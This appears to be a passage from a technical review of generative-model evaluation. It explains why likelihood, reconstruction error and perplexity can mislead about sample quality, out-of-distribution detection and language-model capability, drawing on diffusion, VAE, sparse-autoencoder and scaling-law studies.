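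*Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of different noise levels by combining two pretrained diffusion models without further training. EDM, designed for image quality, removes the heavy noise at the start of sampling. VDM, trained for likelihood, takes over once the noise falls below a chosen level. In the table, VDM's share is the part of the noise scale, measured in λ, that it covers.

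| VDM's share | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet32, bits per dimension | ImageNet32, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (EDM alone) | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| 30% | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
| 80% | 2.63 | 7.67 | 3.72 | 7.15 |
| All (VDM alone) | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

On CIFAR-10, giving VDM the lowest 30 per cent of the noise scale improves the likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, or more than 1,200 nats per image, and leaves FID practically unchanged. As VDM's share goes from 30 to 80 per cent, the likelihood barely changes but FID nearly quadruples. This is much stronger evidence than the artificial mixtures, because every model in the table is a working image generator. The trade-off between the two scores isn't inevitable, since the merged model with a 30 per cent VDM share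 matches or slightly beats both of its components on both scores.

The result is limited because Esfandiari and colleagues chose the switching point by looking at the scores, the best point differed between the two datasets, and all the images were tiny. They don't claim the best results on either score. An earlier method, the consistency trajectory model, reached 2.43 bits per dimension and an FID of 1.87 on CIFAR-10, but it used a GAN loss and data augmentation, and its likelihood calculation handled whole-number pixel values differently.

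Other recent work finds a weak or unpredictable relation. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with a better log-likelihood often have a slightly worse FID. However, its own method had both the best likelihood and the lowest FID among several models with similar likelihoods. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of combining several diffusion models, found that changes in the score-matching loss, which is closely related to likelihood, don't reliably predict changes in FID. (Comparisons between diffusion models that work on differently compressed images have the same problem, according to *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026).)

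These results suggest that likelihood is a poor measure of sample quality when models weight noise levels differently. Better predictions at every noise level would improve both, but a difference of a few tenths of a bit per dimension between two models may come entirely from details that nobody can see.

### The images of highest density

People use the average likelihood of held-out images to evaluate a whole model, but they also use the likelihood of a single image, for example to pick the best of a model's samples. This doesn't work well either. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) took 12,000 images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. This strongly favoured simple images with clean backgrounds, which were not necessarily better.

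Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then leaves out the random noise that a diffusion model usually adds at each remaining step. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce the most probable clean image given the noisy one. Real images aren't, but the method still finds images with unusually high densities. On CIFAR-10, they compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher density.

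On larger pictures, stopping the random steps at high noise gave blank images, stopping at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, and stopping at low noise gave blurry photographs. The training data contained no cartoons. An ordinary sampler almost never produces such images, even though the model gives them far higher densities than it gives the realistic images the sampler does produce.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 blurred and unblurred images, the log-density had a 97 per cent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its size as a compressed PNG file. The correlation would probably be weaker, and could be much weaker, among unblurred photographs alone, because six-sevenths of the images were blurred, some very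 heavily.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

If a model gives low density to anything unlike its training data, a threshold on the density should detect unusual inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 as a way to check the inputs of a neural network. A hospital could, for instance, train a density model on normal scans and have a doctor look at any scan to which the model gives a density below the threshold.

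Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with the normalising flow Glow. They trained it on one dataset and calculated the likelihood of images from others. The datasets included CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes).

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
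|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gives pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The average difference is about 2,300 nats per image. Histograms show that likelihoods are higher across the whole set of house numbers, so a few outliers don't explain the difference. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would accept the house numbers and flag the new pictures of animals and vehicles first.

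The same thing happened with a VAE, with PixelCNN (an autoregressive model), and with Glow models trained on ImageNet and on photographs of celebrities. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, the effect runs in only one direction, and a model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than house numbers.

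Glow and PixelCNN are no longer leading image generators, but newer models behave similarly. Karczewski and colleagues' results show that diffusion models give higher density to simple images, and Friedman and Weiss found that modern GANs, with added noise, tend to give higher density to images from outside their training data.

### Typical sets

None of these models produces house numbers when it is trained on animals and vehicles. It is normal in high dimensions for a model to give an image a high density and never generate it. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet in practice about 100 of the tosses will be tails. Any particular sequence with 100 tails is less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them.

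A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, behaves in the same way. Its log-density at a point x is

ln p(x) = −(3072/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The density is highest at the centre, where ‖x‖² is 0. Each of the 3,072 coordinates has an average square of 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072 over samples, and the average log-density of a sample is 1,536 nats below the peak. Almost all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The chance that a sample lands less than half that far from the centre is below 1 in 10^400, because so little volume is near the centre.

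In information theory, the typical set is the region where nearly all of a distribution's samples fall, and the log-density there is close to its average. If the Gaussian were a model of images and its centre were a plain grey picture, that picture would have the highest density, but the model would almost never produce it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. They ask whether an input's log-density is close to the average, and flag it if it is too high as well as if it is too low. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

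| −(1/M) Σ ln p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate by averaging −ln p over the training images. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of M images from a validation set and see how large the statistic gets for normal data. The test detected several of the unusual datasets from the 2018 experiments, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one type of model to another.

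A test based on a single number can miss obvious anomalies. For example, a picture in which one value is 55.4 and all the others are zero looks nothing like a sample from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian. But its squared distance from the centre is 3,072, so its log-density is exactly average and it passes. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test fails whenever the typical set of the unusual data lies inside the model's typical set.

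### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Typical sets explain how the model can give house numbers a high density without generating them, but not why it gives them a higher density than the training images. Hyunsun Choi and colleagues, who independently found the same result for SVHN, considered typicality and concluded that it wasn't a crucial factor.

The explanation in the 2018 paper is that house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them. This can happen even with a perfect model. For example, if a Gaussian model has a variance of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions and fits the distribution of its training data perfectly, inputs with the same mean and a variance of ½ still have an average log-density 768 nats higher than the model's own samples.

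To extend the argument to a neural network, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the shared mean. For a simplified version of Glow, the advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 is then approximately

(1/2σ²) × (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance between the datasets in the three colour channels. The coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise that the flow turns into images. Since every term is a square times a positive number, the advantage can't be negative, whatever the weights. This explains why the effect goes in only one direction and why averaging several models didn't help. The approximation also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood, and it did for both datasets. But the approximation is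 crude, and the formula applies only to the simplified Glow.

A second explanation is image complexity. The negative log-likelihood a model assigns to an image, in bits, is the length to which the model could compress it. Once a model has learned that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, it can compress a smooth image to a short length, even if the image looks like nothing in the training set. Karczewski and colleagues' results with file sizes and blurring fit this explanation well, as does the very high likelihood of single-colour images.

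*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the effect to local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image can change and remain plausible under the model. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, so if a region is 1,000 times denser than its surroundings but so thin that its volume is a billion times smaller, the model will hardly ever produce a sample from it. According to this explanation, simple images lie in such thin regions. The paper's detector accepts an input as normal only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high enough. This detector did much better than likelihood alone. However, the method of estimating local dimension in diffusion models gives very different values from older methods, although its ranking of images seems reliable enough for detection.

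These explanations are hard to separate by experiment, because a smooth image usually has low variance, compresses well and has a low local dimension. Under each explanation, the likelihood of an image depends heavily on features that have little to do with what the image shows.

Likelihood ratios are an attempt to remove those features. Ren and colleagues (2019), whose work the typicality paper describes, trained a second model on perturbed copies of the data to capture only background statistics. A detector then uses

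ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

If smoothness adds 2,000 nats to an image's log-likelihood under both models, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels that contribution. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the model to assign low density to an extra set of unusual images. Both approaches need an assumption about what the anomalies will look like, made through the choice of perturbations or extra images.

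### Density depends on how the data are recorded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, even for someone who knows the true density. Their argument begins with the fact that the same data can be recorded in different ways. If f is a reversible change of representation, then in one dimension the density becomes

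p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres long, and every length is equally likely. The probability density over edge length is then the same for all cubes. If the factory records volume instead, the density at the smallest cube is nine times the density at the largest. The cubes haven't changed, and neither has the share that falls between any two sizes, but a detector that flags low densities would now flag the large cubes.

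Le Lan and Dinh extend this to many dimensions. Under weak conditions, a reversible transformation can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has the same density. A density threshold then can't distinguish between any two points, and a typicality test accepts them all. Other transformations can give each point any chosen density, and can even reverse the original ranking completely. Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomalous input should remain anomalous when it is recorded in another format, so density alone can't determine whether it is anomalous.

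Nobody records photographs in such contrived ways, but the experiments with SVHN suggest that ordinary pixel values often don't work well enough either. The argument also applies only to continuous data. PixelCNN gives actual probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling a finite set of images doesn't change their probabilities, yet PixelCNN still gave higher probabilities to house numbers. Dependence on the representation therefore doesn't fully explain those experiments.

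The argument is a reason to prefer likelihood ratios to density thresholds and typicality tests. A change of representation multiplies both densities in a ratio by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio measures how much more likely an input is under the training distribution than under an alternative distribution, which someone has to choose. A hospital that wants to catch scans from a faulty machine would need a different alternative from a hospital looking for rare diseases.

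## Does better reconstruction by an autoencoder lead to better generation?

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Unlike in an RBM, training reduces the reconstruction error directly, so a low error on new images shows that the autoencoder does what its developers trained it to do, but not that the decoder can generate images.

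The simplest example of perfect reconstruction with poor generation is a network that copies its input. If the code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, the encoder and decoder can pass the pixel values through unchanged and reconstruct every image perfectly. Generating a new image requires a new code, usually drawn from a prior such as a standard Gaussian. The decoder copies this code too, so the output is white noise.

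A shorter code rules out plain copying, but the same problem can remain. Training on reconstruction alone teaches the decoder to decode the codes of real images, wherever the encoder puts them. If those codes all lie near 50 and the prior produces numbers between −3 and 3, the decoder receives codes unlike any in its training, and its output may be unusable.

### Distortion and rate

A VAE deals with this by penalising codes that stray from the prior. The penalty is part of the lower bound that VAEs train on, which is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write it as

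ELBO = −(D + R)

D = average of −ln p(x|z)

R = average of ln [q(z|x) / p(z)]

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for an image x, and the averages run over images and their codes. The distortion D is the reconstruction error, expressed as a negative log-probability. The rate R is the information the code carries beyond the prior p(z). If the encoder gives every image the prior itself, the rate is zero and the code reveals nothing about the image.

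Suppose two VAEs trained on black-and-white digits both have a bound of −100 nats. The high-rate model has a distortion of 10 and a rate of 90, and the low-rate model has a distortion of 90 and a rate of 10. The high-rate model loses only about 0.013 nats per pixel, so its reconstructions are nearly exact. The low-rate model's code can distinguish about e^10, or 22,000, alternatives. That is enough to specify which digit to draw and roughly how slanted or thick it is, but not every pixel, so if the model is given a 2, it will probably return a somewhat different 2.

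The bound doesn't determine what either model generates, but it does limit where the errors can be. Let H be the entropy of the data and I the information that the codes carry about the images. The total error splits into two parts:

D + R − H = (R − I) + (D − (H − I))

R − I measures how far the codes of real images, taken together, are from the prior. The rest of the error measures how far the decoder is from the best one for those codes. Alemi and colleagues show that I lies between H − D and R. If H is 80 nats, I is between 70 and 80 nats in the high-rate model, so the mismatch with the prior is at least 10 nats. In the low-rate model, the mismatch is at most 10 nats, and the decoder accounts for the rest of the error.

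A mismatch of 10 nats can ruin the samples. For example, the codes of real images might fill a region that contains only 1/22,000 of the prior's probability, so a code drawn from the prior would almost never resemble a real one. The high-rate model takes nearly every pixel from the code, so it would almost always produce a malformed picture. The low-rate model's decoder supplies most of the picture itself, so a poor code does less damage, although a poor decoder could still spoil the result.

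Alemi and colleagues trained 12 VAE architectures on black-and-white MNIST with the loss D + βR. A β below 1 favours accurate reconstruction. These are four runs of one architecture, which has an autoregressive decoder:

| β | Rate | Distortion | Bound | Reconstructions | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly pixel-perfect | Very poor |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | Same digit and style | Visibly degraded |
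| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | Same digit, different details | Very good |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Unrelated to the input | Good |

Of the four models, the one with the worst samples has the lowest reconstruction error. The bound is a better guide to sample quality because it falls sharply as the samples get worse. But it hardly distinguishes the last two models, and in one of them the decoder ignores the code completely, so an 8 can be reconstructed as a 3. Alemi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

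In theory, a VAE could reconstruct perfectly and still reach the best possible bound, with D = 0 and R = H, but none of the 12 architectures came close to doing this. Alemi and colleagues think the architectures' priors were probably not flexible enough to match such detailed codes.

### Diffusion models that generate codes

Many current image generators learn the distribution of codes instead of fixing it in advance. In latent diffusion, developers train an autoencoder, then train a diffusion model on the codes it produces for real images. To make a new image, the diffusion model generates a code and the decoder turns it into pixels. A perfect diffusion model would remove the mismatch between generated codes and the codes of real images.

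Whether better reconstruction leads to better generation depends on how hard the autoencoder's codes are to learn. Researchers usually compare two FID scores, and lower is better for both. Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares reconstructions with real images, and generation FID (gFID) compares generated images with real ones.

In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) varied the size of the autoencoder's code and kept the rest of the design the same. Their autoencoders divide a 256 by 256 image into a 16 by 16 grid and describe each position with 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger diffusion model on each kind of code, for 80 passes through ImageNet. They also trained versions of the autoencoder with an extra loss that aligns the codes with the features of DINOv2, a network that learned to represent image content without labels.

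| Numbers per position | Aligned with DINOv2 | rFID | gFID, smaller model | gFID, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | No | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | No | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |
| 16 | Yes | 0.56 | 19.25 | 8.49 |
| 32 | Yes | 0.33 | 19.93 | 8.40 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.23 | 29.86 | 13.24 |

Without alignment, each increase in code size improves reconstruction but makes generation worse. A larger code preserves more detail, but the diffusion model then has to learn a distribution over more numbers with the same amount of training. When Yao and colleagues increased the diffusion model from 0.1 to 1.6 billion parameters, the gap in generation quality between codes with 16 and 32 numbers narrowed but didn't close.

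However, reconstruction and generation can improve together. With the larger diffusion model, aligned codes of 32 numbers beat unaligned codes of 16 on both scores. For a given code size, alignment always made reconstruction slightly worse and generation better. So the arrangement of the codes matters as well as their size.

### Why accurate codes can be hard to generate

*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* offers an explanation for why better reconstruction may not lead to better generation. Reconstruction is easier when the codes of different images are far apart, because the decoder is less likely to confuse them. But diffusion models produce new images partly by interpolating between training examples, and a code halfway between two distant codes may not correspond to any sensible image.

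For example, suppose an encoder represents each of two equally common images by a single number, −1 or +1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A decoder that picks the image with the nearer number is wrong 16 per cent of the time. If training moves the numbers to −3 and +3, the decoder is wrong only 0.13 per cent of the time. But codes near 0, which used to be as common as any others, are now about 45 times rarer than codes near −3 or +3, so the decoder is rarely trained on them. If a diffusion model produces a code near 0, the decoder will probably turn it into a bad picture.

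The paper tests this idea on 13 published autoencoders by training new diffusion models on the codes of each. Three measures that compare each image with its own reconstruction had correlations of −0.73 to −0.79 with gFID for the larger diffusion model, so autoencoders with smaller errors tended to give worse generated images. rFID had a correlation of −0.06, which makes it practically useless for choosing among these autoencoders.

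The paper's own measure, interpolated FID, did much better, with a correlation of 0.89. It averages each image's code with that of a close neighbour, decodes the result and computes the FID of the decoded pictures. In autoencoders trained only for reconstruction, an image's nearest neighbour often shows something unrelated, and the average of the two codes decodes to an invalid picture.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiment by Yao and colleagues. Five of the 13 autoencoders were trained only for reconstruction, while the other eight had additional objectives, most of them meant to make generation easier. Much of the negative correlation could come from this difference rather than from reconstruction accuracy. The figure of 0.89 is also probably somewhat optimistic, because the paper compared versions of the measure on the same autoencoders that produced this figure.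 A simpler version, with linear interpolation and a single neighbour, reached 0.78.

### Encoders that never learned to reconstruct

If training for reconstruction spreads the codes out badly, developers can leave the encoder out of that training. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze existing image-recognition networks to use as encoders and trained only a decoder. They compared DINOv2 with SigLIP2, which learned to match images to captions, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. They also tried adding noise to the codes while training the decoder, because a diffusion model never produces exactly the codes that the encoder would.

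| Encoder | rFID, ordinary decoder | gFID, ordinary decoder | rFID, noise-trained decoder | gFID, noise-trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 4.81 | 0.57 | 4.28 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 6.69 | 0.82 | 4.93 |
| MAE | 0.16 | 16.14 | 0.28 | 8.38 |

MAE gives by far the best reconstructions but the worst generated images. For all three encoders, training the decoder with noise makes reconstructions less accurate but improves the generated images. This is even clearer evidence, because the encoder and its codes stay the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues likewise argue in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* that tolerance of small sampling errors is crucial to the quality of generated images.

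The DINOv2 code contains 256 × 768 numbers, exactly as many as the pixel values in the image. A large code therefore doesn't have to be a bad one. Zheng and colleagues also trained diffusion models directly on pixels, with the same 768 numbers per position. This amounts to using the copying network as the autoencoder, with no reconstruction error at all. The gFID was 51.09, compared with 4.28 for DINOv2 codes. (Pixels aren't hopeless, since specially designed pixel models do far better after longer training.)

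The ranking of autoencoders also depends on the diffusion model. A standard diffusion model reached a gFID of 23.08 on DINOv2 codes, much worse than its 7.13 on the codes of the VAE from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Zheng and colleagues then shifted training towards heavier noise, since a given amount of noise hides less when each position has more numbers. This reduced the gFID on DINOv2 codes to 4.81, with no change to the autoencoder or its rFID.

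The width of the diffusion model matters too. Zheng and colleagues prove that if its layers have d numbers per position and the code has n, with d smaller than n, then its average loss when it learns a single image is at least

(n − d) / n

The model has to predict random noise in all n directions, but its output can vary in only d of them. With d = 384 and n = 768, the formula gives a loss of 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52. A model of width 768 reached 0.024. A researcher who tested only the narrow model might have concluded that the code was unsuitable for generation.

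### When reconstruction sets a ceiling

The decoder produces every generated picture. If the diffusion model were perfect, its codes would have the same distribution as the codes of real images. The generated pictures would then have the same distribution as reconstructions, and the gFID would be about equal to the rFID. If the decoder blurs small lettering in every reconstruction, even a perfect diffusion model will generate pictures with blurred lettering.

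This ceiling matters little when the diffusion model performs far below it. Without alignment, Yao and colleagues' smaller model had a gFID of 21.20 at best, with an rFID of 0.43, so nearly all the error came from generating the codes. Zheng and colleagues' best model had a gFID of 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance, which uses a weaker model to steer sampling. Its decoder had an rFID of 0.57, so better reconstruction could make a noticeable difference.

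One of their comparisons fits this explanation well. For images of 512 by 512 pixels, they either trained on full-size codes or reused the smaller codes with a decoder that doubles the resolution. Reusing the smaller codes raised rFID from 0.53 to 0.97 and gFID by about the same amount, from 1.13 to 1.61. The diffusion models also differed, so the decoder may not account for the whole increase in gFID.

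Recent work tries to improve reconstruction without making the codes harder to generate. *RecTok* (2025) reports that generation kept improving as its codes got larger, the opposite of the trend in Yao and colleagues' unaligned autoencoders. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) finds that frozen DINOv2 codes are quick to fit but limit the detail in reconstructions. Tuning the encoder for reconstruction preserves more detail, but makes even a single image harder to fit with the usual training target. Training the diffusion model to predict the clean code instead improved its results on text-to-image benchmarks. Part of the conflict between reconstruction and generation therefore seems to come from how developers train diffusion models.

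Accurate reconstruction is a goal in itself when a user supplies the picture. If a program edits a photograph by encoding it, changing the latent code and decoding the result, reconstruction errors can alter faces or lettering that the user wanted to keep.

### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Sparse autoencoders serve a different purpose, which is to interpret language models. Their inputs are a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on while it processes text. The code usually has many more numbers than the input, called features, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept and helps to explain or predict the model's behaviour. A common loss is

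‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where x is the original activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations into its features and achieve perfect reconstruction, leaving them as hard to interpret as before.

Even with the penalty, a lower loss can go with worse features. Suppose a language model represents "animal" by a direction a and adds a perpendicular direction d when the animal is a dog, both of length 1. A sparse autoencoder with separate features for a and d reconstructs a dog perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. Another, with features for a and the combined direction a + d, also reconstructs a dog perfectly, but with only one active feature and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training will favour the second autoencoder, although its "animal" feature stays off for every dog,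 a problem known as feature absorption.

Benchmarks therefore test the features themselves. *SAEBench* (2025) measures absorption and uses sparse probing to test whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. It also tests whether a written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active (automated interpretability) and whether suppressing features removes particular knowledge from the model (unlearning). *CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, evaluates interpretability through contrasting examples. Two sparse autoencoders with the same reconstruction loss can differ on any of these tests, as the dog example shows for absorption.

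Reconstruction still limits what the features can explain, since they can't account for information the autoencoder has lost. But the average error is a poor way to find such losses. If a concept occurs in one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared length when it does, leaving it out raises the average relative error by about 0.0001 percentage points. Researchers would then have no feature for that concept when predicting the model's behaviour on those tokens.

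## What does perplexity say about a language model?

Perplexity is a language model's log-likelihood on another scale. The model reads a text that it did not see in training and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)]

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 0.1, its perplexity on that text is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers minimise during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

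Perplexity involves no estimation error, but it can still be a poor guide to what people want from a model, such as correct answers, good writing and safe behaviour.

### What the average hides

Suppose a 1,000-token contract contains the sentence "The tenant may not sublet", and a model's probability for "not" drops from 0.9 to 0.01 while all its other probabilities stay the same. The average loss rises by ln(0.9/0.01)/1,000, or 0.0045 nats, so perplexity rises by only 0.45 per cent, for example from 10 to 10.045. Yet the model now almost certainly gets "not" wrong, and the meaning of the sentence depends on that word. Raising the probability of every other token by less than half a per cent of its value would bring perplexity back to 10.

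In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that such mistakes must exist for a wide class of transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The models' task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. In these networks, changing one bit of a very long prompt barely changes the output probabilities. So if a model can confidently copy some string at any length, there is a long string, different in a single bit, that it will miscopy as the original. As the strings get longer, the log-perplexity of the failed copy approaches that of the correct one, because only one bit is wrong. Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, showed the same trend on strings of zeros with a one at the end, although its results were noisy.

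One remedy is to look at the pivotal tokens separately. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens and checks how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those tokens. This requires knowing which tokens are pivotal, which is easy in sentence pairs written for the test but much harder in a contract.

Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is, even when there is only one token to predict. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has the same confidence c in its answer, its log-perplexity is

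−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65. Another that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. Someone choosing by perplexity would therefore pick the less accurate model. The more confident model would have to be right 89 per cent of the time to match the other's perplexity.

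Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to decide whether each contained an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity strongly predicted higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. This is a single toy task, but it suggests that perplexity is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

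### Tokenisers, test texts and context lengths

Two models' perplexities aren't comparable if their tokenisers split the text differently. *Parameter Golf* (2026) reports that tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 cover about 2.4 bytes each, and tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 about 3.7. (An unaccented English letter takes up one byte.) If two models with these vocabularies both need one bit per byte to encode a text, their perplexities are 2^2.4, or 5.3, and 2^3.7, or 13, although they predict the text equally well. Researchers therefore often report

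bits per byte = −(Σ log₂ p) / (number of bytes in the text)

As with images, this also measures compression. A model that needs one bit per byte could shrink the text to 12.5% of its original size. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scores language models by this percentage.

Scores on different texts aren't comparable even after dividing by bytes, because a tax form is easier to predict than a poem. Context length also affects the score, since a model given more of the preceding text has more information about what comes next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore gave every model in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* the same 1,900-token context.

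### Scaling laws and benchmark averages

Developers rely on pre-training loss partly because it falls so predictably as models grow. The most widely used formula is

loss = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to small models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the law holds for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only for well-tuned ones. When they tried four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size, no law was visible. With 256 combinations they got an accurate one.

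A smooth loss is useful only if lower loss goes with better performance. Huang and colleagues compared 31 base models, which have gone through pre-training but no later tuning, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured bits per character on web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using the most recent text possible so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. About three million characters of text were enough for a stable result.

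That is strong evidence that perplexity separates weak base models from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it separates close competitors, because a line with a typical error of three points can't reliably order two models whose scores differ by one. The models also ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at both predicting text and answering questions. The choice of text also mattered, since the correlation was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because of signs that these models had trained on benchmark questions. If they had, their benchmark scores were probably more misleading than their compression scores.

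The models in that study are now old, and a later study of newer code models didn't find the same straight line. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) at first saw no clear correlation, partly because some models gave answers in a format the test programs couldn't read. On one benchmark, the pre-processed output of StarCoder2-3B, a small model, contained 136 empty answers, and brief training on about 5,000 correctly formatted examples reduced this to one. After such training, and with a wider range of coding tasks, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, a form that Xuyang and colleagues chose after comparing several fits. On this fit, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, which can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100 per cent.

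### Individual tasks and different training data

Averages over many benchmarks hide many irregular results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, followed no clear trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, because they deliberately studied only well-trained models, whose abilities had probably already appeared.

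Changing the text used to measure perplexity can even reverse a comparison between models. The same paper used questions about conversations to test models trained on either C4, a collection of web pages, or RedPajama, a broader mixture. Models trained on RedPajama did better than those trained on C4 at a given perplexity on C4, but worse at a given perplexity on computer code. This is probably because the models trained on more code had a better perplexity on code without being any better at following conversations.

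Holding the training data fixed removes much of this problem. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training data determine how losses on different texts and tasks relate to each other. Model size, tokeniser and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. Lourie and colleagues build on this result in their later paper on small models, where they assume that models with the same training data and perplexity have the same capabilities.

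But even changing only the tokeniser can cause trouble. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports a relatively weak correlation between bits per byte and results in grammar, mathematics and coding across models with different tokenisers. The paper's explanation is that a task score depends on only part of the bits needed to encode the correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, the number of bits is

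−log₂(total probability of all options) − log₂(share of that total on the correct option)

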